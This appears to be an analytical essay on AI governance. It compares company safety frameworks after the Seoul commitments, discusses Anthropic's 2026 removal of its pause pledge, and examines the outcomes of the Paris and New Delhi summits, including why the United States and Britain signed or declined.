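
A company can publish a framework on time and still promise very little in it. METR's December 2025 review checked each of the twelve frameworks for certain elements, including three that correspond to the central Seoul promises: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI scored the same twelve companies' frameworks on how firm and detailed they are.

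| Company | Thresholds | Halting deployment | Halting development | SaferAI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy of May 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
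| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had a framework with all three elements, even by METR's fairly generous test, which counts an element if it is present at all.

The SaferAI scores are based on 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and called the result an "aspirational benchmark". The median score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could do a good deal better by adopting practices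 already in use.

The study has other limits. It assessed what companies wrote, so a company with careful habits but a short document would score badly. It also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Scoring involves judgement too. Microsoft says plainly that it will "pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, yet it scored no more than 25% for its policy on halting.

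In Seoul, the companies agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for measurable thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying what counts as meaningful. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but does not define it. OpenAI defines the harm more precisely, as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

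The companies had also promised to explain how they chose their thresholds, with input from trusted outsiders. Stelling and colleagues found that none had documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance on it. This is a clearer failure than the low overall scores, because the companies had agreed to this standard.

The differences are larger on safeguards. Amazon describes the security around its models over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards it uses. Naver describes no such measures, and xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards". Nearly all the companies are weakest on the risk of a model evading human control, one of the two dangers the ministers had singled out. They mostly describe research they intend to do on it.

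The promises to halt vary in strength. OpenAI commits to stopping development at its highest capability level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. Meta promises to stop if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and it cannot reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" means Meta could continue with a dangerous model if another company already offered something similar. xAI says it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

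xAI also illustrates how a framework can change. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, in August, contained neither, and that xAI gave no clear justification. In July, between the two, the company had released a model, Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. It had also released Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised to share such results. The final framework does contain some numbers. One condition for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and another is that it is dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty.

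### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Anthropic had the highest marks from both the Midas Project and SaferAI, so its decision to drop a pledge in 2026 drew particular attention. Its Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from any company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version set out AI Safety Levels, each with the protections that a model of a given capability would need, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early wording, under which the company would temporarily stop training stronger models if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures".

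The version of Anthropic's policy in force when METR did its review still made a firm commitment. If a model in training needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". ASL-3 is the third of its safety levels. The promise to pause closely matched clause IV of the Seoul commitments.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its scaling policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and regular "Risk Reports", with provisions for external review. It also includes recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

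The company gave several reasons. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of using the policy had shown its benefits and shortcomings, and that the company wanted to make its decisions more transparent. It cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in comments to Business Insider, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

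Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. His account of the warning is consistent with a clause that Stelling and colleagues had already found in the earlier policy, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. OpenAI has a similar clause.

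Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any such promise from an AI company worthless. He also described a wider worry: "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

Whether Anthropic also broke its Seoul promise depends on how the text is read. Clause IV has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. A company that might carry on with a model because others are doing so has given up the central part of that clause, which was meant for cases where stopping is expensive. But the signatories had also reserved the right to change their approaches if they gave public reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length. Stelling and colleagues noted the loss of the pledge, but contrasted Anthropic's openness with xAI's unexplained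 changes. Anthropic can claim to have followed the rules on a literal reading, though I doubt that will reassure many of the people who welcomed the promise in 2024.

The argument about competitors is harder to dismiss. A company that stops alone falls behind, and another company's model may create the same danger anyway. The Seoul commitments partly addressed this, because the companies made the same promise at the same time. But six of the twenty then published nothing, others left out the conditions for stopping, and no government had agreed to enforce the promise. Anthropic could reasonably doubt that its competitors would stop too, but its own withdrawal gave them another reason to doubt the shared promise.

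Law may hold companies to some of these promises. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is close to clause IV of the Seoul commitments, though companies still assess the risks themselves. In California, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. The fines make it more expensive to break a published promise, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

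## Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign in Paris?

Britain said it did not sign the Paris Statement in February 2025 because it wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more attention to national security. Reuters and the Law Gazette reported that the United States gave no reason at the time, so any explanation of its decision relies on its officials' speeches and unnamed sources. The Law Gazette suggested that the two governments had refused for opposite reasons. That seems right, although neither identified a sentence it could not accept.

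### How France widened the agenda

In Paris, safety became part of "Trust in AI", one of five themes. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists the other four as global governance, innovation and culture, the future of work, and public service AI. The last, which the organisers also called public-interest AI, meant developing AI tools and data for public needs such as health and education, and giving more people access to them.

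A working group prepared each theme. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, more than 700 "stakeholders" took part in the groups, and the organisers consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations. India's role as co-chair began well before the summit. The Indian official Abhishek Singh and the French official Henri Verdier led the governance group, which for seven months brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Singh and Verdier said the group wanted to map AI governance, from technical standards to safety frameworks. The sentence about mapping that negotiators cut from the Paris text at the last minute probably referred to this work.

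Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, explained its emphasis on action in a podcast on Audioboom. She praised the earlier summits for agreeing voluntary commitments, but thought governments had to "move to concrete actions" at some point. She also wanted a conversation that was not only for "the happy few".

"Action" also had a more commercial meaning. In CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli took it to mean the adoption of AI, and wrote that Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity rather than risk. More than 1,000 people attended, which she thought made consensus harder but helped France to attract investors. In his own speech, Macron answered President Donald Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill" with "plug, baby, plug", advertising French nuclear power to companies that need electricity for data centres.

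### What the Paris Statement contains

The copy from the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories, though published counts differ. They agreed on six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides
- ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy"
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
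- using AI in ways that benefit workers and labour markets
- making AI sustainable "for people and the planet"
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

Few governments would object to most of these aims, and none of the aims requires a government to do anything in particular. The projects that follow are more specific. The signatories announced a platform and "incubator" for public-interest AI, the one Italy wanted more details about. They also noted that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy data.

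The signatories backed a network of observatories to study how AI affects jobs, training and working conditions. Australia joined, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the network as a voluntary platform for "knowledge exchange, capacity-building, and dialogue". Members do not have to change their labour laws.

The signatories looked mainly to the United Nations for global governance. They reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact. The summit therefore gave political support to a UN plan but added little to it.

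The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety, compared with six in the ministers' statement in Seoul. The signatories accepted that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the two earlier summits, and "note[d]" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity", which would include disinformation, and to keep working on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

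The missing risks are better evidence than the verb "noted" that governments had changed their priorities. An article from eTrade for all argued that "noted" falls just short of ignoring the safety commitments, but the leaders in Seoul had also only "noted" these commitments on the day the companies made them.

### What American officials said

Vice-President JD Vance addressed the summit on 11 February. Vance (2025), in *Remarks*, said that his subject was AI opportunity rather than safety, which he associated with the title of the British summit. He made four points:

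1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be the partner that other countries chose.
2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would not let anyone turn American AI into a tool for censorship.
4. AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

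His best-known line was that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". At the end, he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

Vance also said that the people who ask most loudly for regulation are often those with an established position in the market, so governments should ask whether a safety rule would help the public or the incumbent. The worry is reasonable because a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. However, the Paris Statement contains no safety rules for companies, and its signatories had made avoiding market concentration one of their priorities.

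Much of Vance's speech was about European law. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and its privacy law, the GDPR, and warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Paris Statement mentions neither law. A contributor to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* pointed out that the Statement promotes international cooperation while leaving countries room to regulate differently. Vance did not mention the Statement, so his speech is better evidence of his government's general outlook than of its reasons for refusing to sign.

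He was open to some international rules, saying that trust required "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it. A year later the American position was harder. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation to New Delhi, where he announced that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He also called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" and complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

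Those three complaints correspond closely to what the signatories of the Paris Statement had supported: environmental sustainability, inclusion and gender equality, and the UN Dialogue. Kratsios's speech is probably the best official guide to the US decision of the year before, although he was not explaining that decision.

### What others inferred about the American refusal

Several more specific explanations come from the press and from analysts:

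- **American demands about the text.** Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence and security institute, that The Times had reported three American conditions. The Statement was not to refer to existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations.
- **Inclusion and multilateralism.** CSIS reported that the Americans disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh called the part about diversity and inclusion "widely speculated".
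- **Regulation.** An unnamed source close to the organisers, cited by PYMNTS, said they had expected the Americans to abstain because of their resistance to strict regulation.

If the Times report was accurate, the United States got only one of the three omissions it wanted. The final text leaves out existential risk but includes the environment and the UN, which would explain the refusal quite well. Regulation is a weaker explanation, because the statement was not binding and so could not have imposed any.

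Timing may have mattered too. Worldcrunch noted that diplomats usually settle such a text over several weeks. Trump had been back in office for only three weeks, and the EU's member states had approved an almost final version five days before Vance spoke, so the new administration had little time to renegotiate a document that reflected other governments' priorities.

The leaders were closer than commentators often suggested when they treated the refusal as a clash between American deregulation and European caution. Caroli thought the Trump administration clearly agreed with Macron's decision to talk less about rights and risks and more about investment. DW reported that Macron wanted less red tape, although he also defended rules as a way to build trust in AI. Ursula von der Leyen spoke immediately after Vance, who had left before she began. She said that leadership in AI was still "up for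 grabs" and promised to speed up European adoption.

### Britain's reasons

The British government said it agreed with much of the Statement. But according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a spokesperson said the Statement lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that Downing Street also said the text did not reflect the government's position on "opportunity and security".

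Ministers later said little more. When Lord Effingham asked about the decision in the House of Lords in July, Baroness Twycross (2025) replied with a letter that repeated the spokesperson's explanation almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

The explanation frustrated people who had read the text. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. But both complaints make some sense if they are about what the text left out. The signatories named many organisations that work on AI governance, from the OECD to the African Union, and asked them to avoid duplication, without saying which should do what. They also left out the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, which had been central to the British summit. The Paris Statement does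 not mention losing control of advanced AI either, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said "would be catastrophic", in a remark quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh.

A British government source told PYMNTS that Britain objected to specific language in the Statement and could not get it changed, but did not identify the language. The Statement's restriction to civil uses of AI cannot fully explain Britain's refusal, because Britain had signed earlier summit texts that took the same approach. It had also accepted vague language on governance at Bletchley Park, where it was the host.

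Many people suspected that Britain was simply following Washington, but the government denied it. A Downing Street spokesperson said the decision "isn't about the US", and the minister Alex Norris gave the same answer in LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’*. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal because it would preserve opportunities to work with American partners.

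Britain had a motive to please Washington, as it was trying to stay on good terms with Trump while he imposed tariffs on steel. But it also signed the separate agreement on sustainability, a subject the Americans reportedly wanted removed from the main text, and it probably wouldn't have done so if pleasing Washington had been its only aim. The American refusal may still have made Britain's decision easier, because Britain would otherwise have been the only prominent absentee among the Western governments that started the series. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, thought the decision risked the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe AI.

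### The money and the new projects

France and its partners announced far more money in Paris than anyone had at the earlier summits:

| Announcement | Size | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in French AI | €109 billion | Mostly private investors |
| InvestAI and the AI Champions initiative | €200 billion | Companies and investors (€150 billion), European Commission (€50 billion) |
| Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI | $400 million to begin with | French government, philanthropies and companies including Google and Salesforce |
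| Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI | 91 members, including 37 technology companies and ten countries | France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union |

Private pledges made up three quarters of the €200 billion European total, although Ó hÉigeartaigh described it as an investment fund and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) described it as an EU investment plan. According to CSIS, more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged €150 billion through a private initiative, and InvestAI added €50 billion.

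Current AI is much smaller but closer to the summit's themes. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* treats it as the public-interest platform in the Paris Statement, with Kenya, Germany and Chile among the founding members. The foundation, led by Martin Tisné, planned to open up valuable data in health, education and the media while protecting privacy, develop models for practical problems, support open standards and tools, and make AI more accountable to the public. The environmental coalition had the vaguer aim of giving sustainability the same weight as security and ethics in international discussions of AI.

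The results of all this by 2026 are much harder to judge. Investors had promised to spend the French money "over the next few years", so even a project on schedule might have produced little after one year. The launch figures for Current AI and the coalition count donations and members, which show support but not results.

The French state's own plans are easier to trace. Macron used the summit to announce a third phase of the national AI strategy, after a first that funded research and a second that tried to spread AI through the economy. France's public audit office, the Cour des comptes (2025), reported in November that the government had specified the outlines of the third phase in the months after the summit. The report confirms that the policy existed, but it does not measure the €109 billion.

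### Did Paris abandon safety?

Ó hÉigeartaigh made the harshest version of the charge, writing that discussions of risk "were not so much deprioritised as excised". Groups that wanted to present new security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report was discussed in a back room. He added that an opening speaker had dismissed existential risk as science fiction.

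Other safety advocates were nearly as blunt. The Future of Life Institute (2024) had recommended in November that the Paris summit build a common understanding of loss of control over AI, and remain the place where all major governments, including China, discuss AI safety. After seeing the Statement, it urged countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", as trade unions had called the Bletchley Park summit for almost the opposite reason.

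The critics have good evidence about the promises made in Seoul. Transformer's *Leaked*, which published the text before the summit, compared it with the earlier declarations and concluded that governments had not built on any of their previous commitments. This was awkward for a host that preferred action to voluntary promises. Paris was the natural time to check progress, because the companies' safety frameworks were due there and ministers had hoped to have proposals for risk thresholds by then. CSIS noted that companies with frameworks did not present them at the event and used the stage to show new products.

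Some people wanted binding rules, which a summit declaration cannot impose. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told a columnist in the Deccan Herald that governments should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements for companies to test their systems before release. Governments could still have promised to pass such laws at home.

The AI Action Summit organisers denied that they had dropped safety. In their press kit, they called safety and security "central to trust" and promised to continue the work of Bletchley Park and Seoul. The Australian department reported that the trust group had dealt with the network of AI safety institutes, the scientific report and the companies' commitments. The government's *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025) announced that France was also setting up a national institute to evaluate AI and its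 security. Officials and researchers kept working on safety, but leaders gave it little time and almost no space in the text they signed.

A better defence of the wider agenda is that critics had complained that the first summit ignored workers and the harms of AI already in use, and Paris gave work its own theme. Abeba Birhane, who studies the social effects of AI, saw "progress in the right direction". In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, she praised the diverse participants and timely subjects, but thought the summit had overlooked corporate power, state surveillance and military AI. Participants interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* felt that the summit had made room for competing visions of AI, but worried about the push towards deregulation.

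Developing countries also became more prominent at the summit. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, warned against leaving the Global South behind. He also said countries needed to work together on standards that "address risks and build trust", ThePrint reported, so a wider agenda could still address risk.

Including more countries and subjects was a good reason to hold a different kind of summit. The weakness in this defence is that France could still have kept a page on severe risks alongside the new themes, roughly as the Seoul ministers had done nine months earlier. The change did not clearly bring more attention to present harms either, since Ó hÉigeartaigh found the discussion of those "notably muted" as well.

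However, he argued that the next host should not recombine extreme risks with inclusion and economic growth, because the combination would satisfy nobody, and that Washington would more easily accept a separate process limited to the most advanced models. Some European officials went further and told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies.

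## What was agreed in New Delhi, and why did so many governments sign?

The United States and Britain signed the New Delhi Declaration, a year after declining to sign the statement from the Paris summit, which France and India co-chaired. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as signatories, including China, Russia and a few that joined late, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. They could agree because the declaration required very little of them. In most of it, governments take note of voluntary projects for spreading AI. The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear anywhere in the text.

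### What India wanted from the summit

The summits began with governments discussing how to control the most advanced AI models. India, the first developing country to host one, used its position to shift the discussion to how people in poorer countries could use AI in farming, health care, schools and public services.

India also wanted to show that a developing country could set the agenda. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, described India's approach as a "third way" between the competing visions of the major AI powers. But Basu (2026) argued in *What India's Push for Global Digital Repositories Tells Us* that India could hardly promote a third way abroad while its ministries, companies and campaigners still disagreed about how to regulate AI at home.

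The organisers arranged the summit under three "sutras", or principles, called People, Planet and Progress. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, defines "People" as AI that protects rights and shares its benefits fairly, "Planet" as using less energy and fewer resources, and "Progress" as economic growth and technical skills.

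Seven "chakras", or themes, came under these, each with a working group. By the government's count, more than 100 countries took part in the groups. The declaration has a section for each theme, and nearly every one ends with something its working group produced.

### The declaration, theme by theme

| Theme | Linked initiative | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Wider access to the basic resources for building AI |
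| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons | A collection of successful AI projects for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note | Shared tools, benchmarks and good practice |
| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions | Links between research bodies |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge | Shared lessons on using AI to widen access to services |
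| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a handbook on workforce development | Training for workers and officials |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for efficient AI and a handbook on infrastructure | AI that uses less energy and costs less |

The *Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI* promotes wider access to computing power, data and open models, which few countries have enough of to build their own AI systems. It also supports innovation that suits local needs. The governments in New Delhi called it a "voluntary and non-binding framework", although The Asia Group, a consultancy, described it as "committing nations" to expand access. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter itself, according to Singh and colleagues, and the others on the declaration's list just acknowledged that it exists.

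The charter therefore cannot change much unless the owners of the resources want it to. Fortune pointed out that the United States and China together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that governments had avoided this issue in the declaration.

The *Global AI Impact Commons* is a website with accounts of AI projects that have already helped a particular group, such as farmers, students or patients. Each entry follows the same format and sets out the results, the partners, and the money, staff and technology the project needed. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system for Indian courtrooms. Singh and colleagues explained that it needs only modest resources and suits countries that share India's common law tradition, and that courts in Africa were already piloting it. Officials in other countries could use such an entry to judge whether the same system would work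 there.

The site was running when they wrote in April 2026, so at least one of the initiatives had been put into practice. They thought it would still need permanent staff and stable funding to stay reliable, and they wanted it to include failures so that a ministry choosing a system would know which ones other governments had abandoned. Basu made a related point about Indian repositories in general, that a list of good examples does not give a poor country the technology or money to copy them and can hide objections from people who think a project did harm.

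The *Trusted AI Commons* is meant to collect tools and tests that anyone can use to check an AI system. The summit organisers and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked developers for open-source tools by 31 March 2026, together with groups including the British AI Security Institute, the French company Mistral AI and Mozilla. The OECD still called the Commons "forthcoming", which suggests that governments had endorsed a plan rather than a working platform.

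The Trusted AI Commons is probably the "AI Safety Commons" under a new name, with the word "safety" removed before the leaders arrived. The "Safe and Trusted AI" working group had proposed the AI Safety Commons for testing and evaluating systems in the Global South. In the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February, the theme was "Secure and Trusted AI" and the platform was the Trusted AI Commons.

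The science network would connect research institutions and let them pool their AI capacity. It would involve only "participating institutions", so a government could endorse the idea without committing any institution to join. The platform for social empowerment is even vaguer. Governments expected it to help countries exchange "learning, knowledge, and scalable practices".

Two themes produced guides instead of networks. Under human capital, governments noted principles for retraining people and a handbook on preparing a workforce for AI, and mentioned schools, vocational courses and training for public officials. Under resilience, innovation and efficiency, they recognised principles for AI that uses less energy, reasoning that cheaper systems would also reach more countries.

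India may be the best test of the efficiency principles. Singh and colleagues reported that India had signed the principles, which support ways to measure how much energy and water AI uses. India is also building data centres quickly, mostly in cities that are short of water. The researchers cited an estimate that Indian data centres would use 358 billion litres of water a year by 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. The principles are voluntary, but the researchers wanted binding rules on water and energy before the building went much further.

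### How the language on severe risk changed

A government official who wanted to find out what the summits have agreed about the worst dangers of AI would get a very different answer from each text:

| Text | What governments wrote about severe risk | What they planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Frontier AI has potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Identify shared risks and study them together |
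| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | A model could "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight | Develop proposals for risk thresholds |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | No severe risk named, though it mentions risks to "information integrity" | Keep addressing the risks to information |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | AI has "potential security aspects" | Nothing specific, though deeper understanding "remains important" |

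Suppose the official wants to argue that a company should test a model for help with biological weapons before releasing it. The Seoul text is the most useful, because ministers named that danger and planned to define when it becomes severe. The Bletchley text supports the general case for testing. The Paris text is little help beyond its mention of companies' earlier voluntary commitments. The New Delhi text offers only general approval of "industry-led voluntary measures", which the company could quote just as easily in its own defence.

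Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul Declaration, six in the Paris text and none in the New Delhi text. The decline is real, but the count understates Seoul's importance because it covers only the leaders' text, and the thresholds are in the ministers' separate statement.

One charitable interpretation of the New Delhi text is that India broadened the discussion from safety to security. But the security of an AI system usually means protecting it from attackers, which is narrower than safety. The OECD gave the example of a system that offers biased medical advice or invents legal precedents, which is unsafe to use even if nobody has hacked it. A model could also be secure in this sense and still help a terrorist or escape its operators' control.

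### Why the wording was easy to accept

The short declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In it, governments "take note of" the charter, the Impact Commons, the science network, the empowerment platform and the guides on skills. In diplomacy, taking note of a project means acknowledging it without approving it or promising to join. They recognised only the "development" of the Trusted AI Commons. They described themselves as "committed" only once, to "advancing our shared aspirations".

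The declaration takes note of the Charter for Democratic Diffusion, which is voluntary, so a country that hopes for cheaper computing power and a country that controls the supply could both endorse it. A declaration that said governments "will provide" affordable computing power would have raised the questions of who pays and whether American companies must sell their best chips to everyone. The drafters also added "while respecting national laws" to the sentence about the charter and "while respecting national sovereignty" to the preamble.

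Basu thought this was India's usual approach. During its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, India had offered to host a global repository of digital public services, and at the UN it had promoted a portal for cooperation on cybersecurity. These projects let India present itself as a leader of the Global South without taking sides in disputes among the United States, the EU, Russia and China. Other governments can also join them without taking sides, and the New Delhi signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba.

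Soft verbs cannot be the whole explanation, however. The Paris Statement was not binding either, and two governments still refused it.

### Why the United States and Britain signed this time

American officials were no keener on global governance a year after Paris, and Kratsios rejected it outright in New Delhi. He liked the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but suspected that the new names were little more than "cosmetic". He also warned countries against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

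He spoke on Friday 20 February, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), and the declaration came out the next day with the United States among the signatories. By his own standard, the text was hard to describe as anything but symbolic. But it did not limit national self-determination, and such limits seem to have been his main objection.

The New Delhi Declaration also comes close to meeting the three conditions that, according to The Times, the Americans had set for the Paris text and France had refused. It mentions neither existential risk nor the UN. It refers to AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", but as a reason to make systems efficient and affordable, and it does not mention the climate.

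India's theme also fitted what the Americans had come to sell. The delegation included senior officials from the State and Commerce departments, and White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the offers they brought:

- a plan to include other countries' leading AI companies in packages of American technology for export
- a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of volunteers, run by the Peace Corps, to help countries put AI into public services
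- a new fund at the World Bank, and loans from American agencies, to help pay for it all
- work on common standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own

Kratsios presented these as a path to "real AI sovereignty". He argued that no country could build everything itself, and that each should adopt the best technology available, keep its data at home and develop its own companies on top of that technology. In practice the best technology would be American, so a declaration in favour of "wide-scale adoption" of AI was good for American business in a way that one about regulating AI might not have been.

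There was also a diplomatic reason to please the host. Fortune reported that, on the sidelines of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, after a period of friction with the United States over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) drew the more hopeful conclusion from the signature that the Trump administration might be open to voluntary cooperation while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. That is consistent with everything the Americans did in New Delhi, but the signature is weak evidence for it because the declaration did not require the United States to cooperate on anything specific. Neither Kratsios's speech nor the White House's account of it mentions the declaration.

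Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the Paris text, citing concerns about global governance and national security. Those concerns apply at least as well to the New Delhi Declaration, which has less about how the world should govern AI and no mention of a specific threat to national security. If they had decided the matter in Paris, Britain should have refused to sign in New Delhi too.

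Two differences from Paris may have helped persuade Britain to sign. The New Delhi text uses the word "secure", a term Britain had adopted for its own AI policy. Days after the Paris summit, the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which was now helping to find tools for the Trusted AI Commons. The United States, which had not signed in Paris, also signed in New Delhi, so Britain could sign without separating itself from Washington. Refusing would have made Britain the only G7 country not to sign. This explanation is an inference from the two texts and their lists of signatories, but it accounts for the change better than the reasons Britain gave for refusing in Paris.

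### What the companies promised

India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a separate set of company promises on 19 February, as reported in ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’*. According to Singh and colleagues, thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They made two voluntary promises:

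1. To publish anonymous, aggregated information about how people use their AI systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
2. To test their systems better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected, especially in the Global South.

Both promises could be useful. Economists who want to know which jobs AI is changing depend heavily on data only the companies hold. The testing promise is also relevant to safety, because a model that behaves well in English may be less reliable in a language its developers hardly tested.

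Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise deals with severe risks or with stopping work on a dangerous model. Several companies signed both sets, and the new promises did not cancel the old ones, but the summit gave nobody a reason to ask about progress on the Seoul commitments. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained to Fortune that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", and that none of it reached the official outcome. But Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, thought it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all", and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

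### The investment pledges

According to the Indian government, investors at the New Delhi summit pledged more than $250 billion for infrastructure and another $20 billion for "deep tech", meaning companies built on advanced research. Fortune, however, reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and deep tech over the next two years.

These are announcements of future spending, and the biggest ones run for much longer than two years:

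| Investor | Pledge | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance Industries and its telecoms company, Jio | $110 billion for AI and data infrastructure | Seven years |
| Adani Group | $100 billion for data centres powered by renewable energy | Until 2035 |
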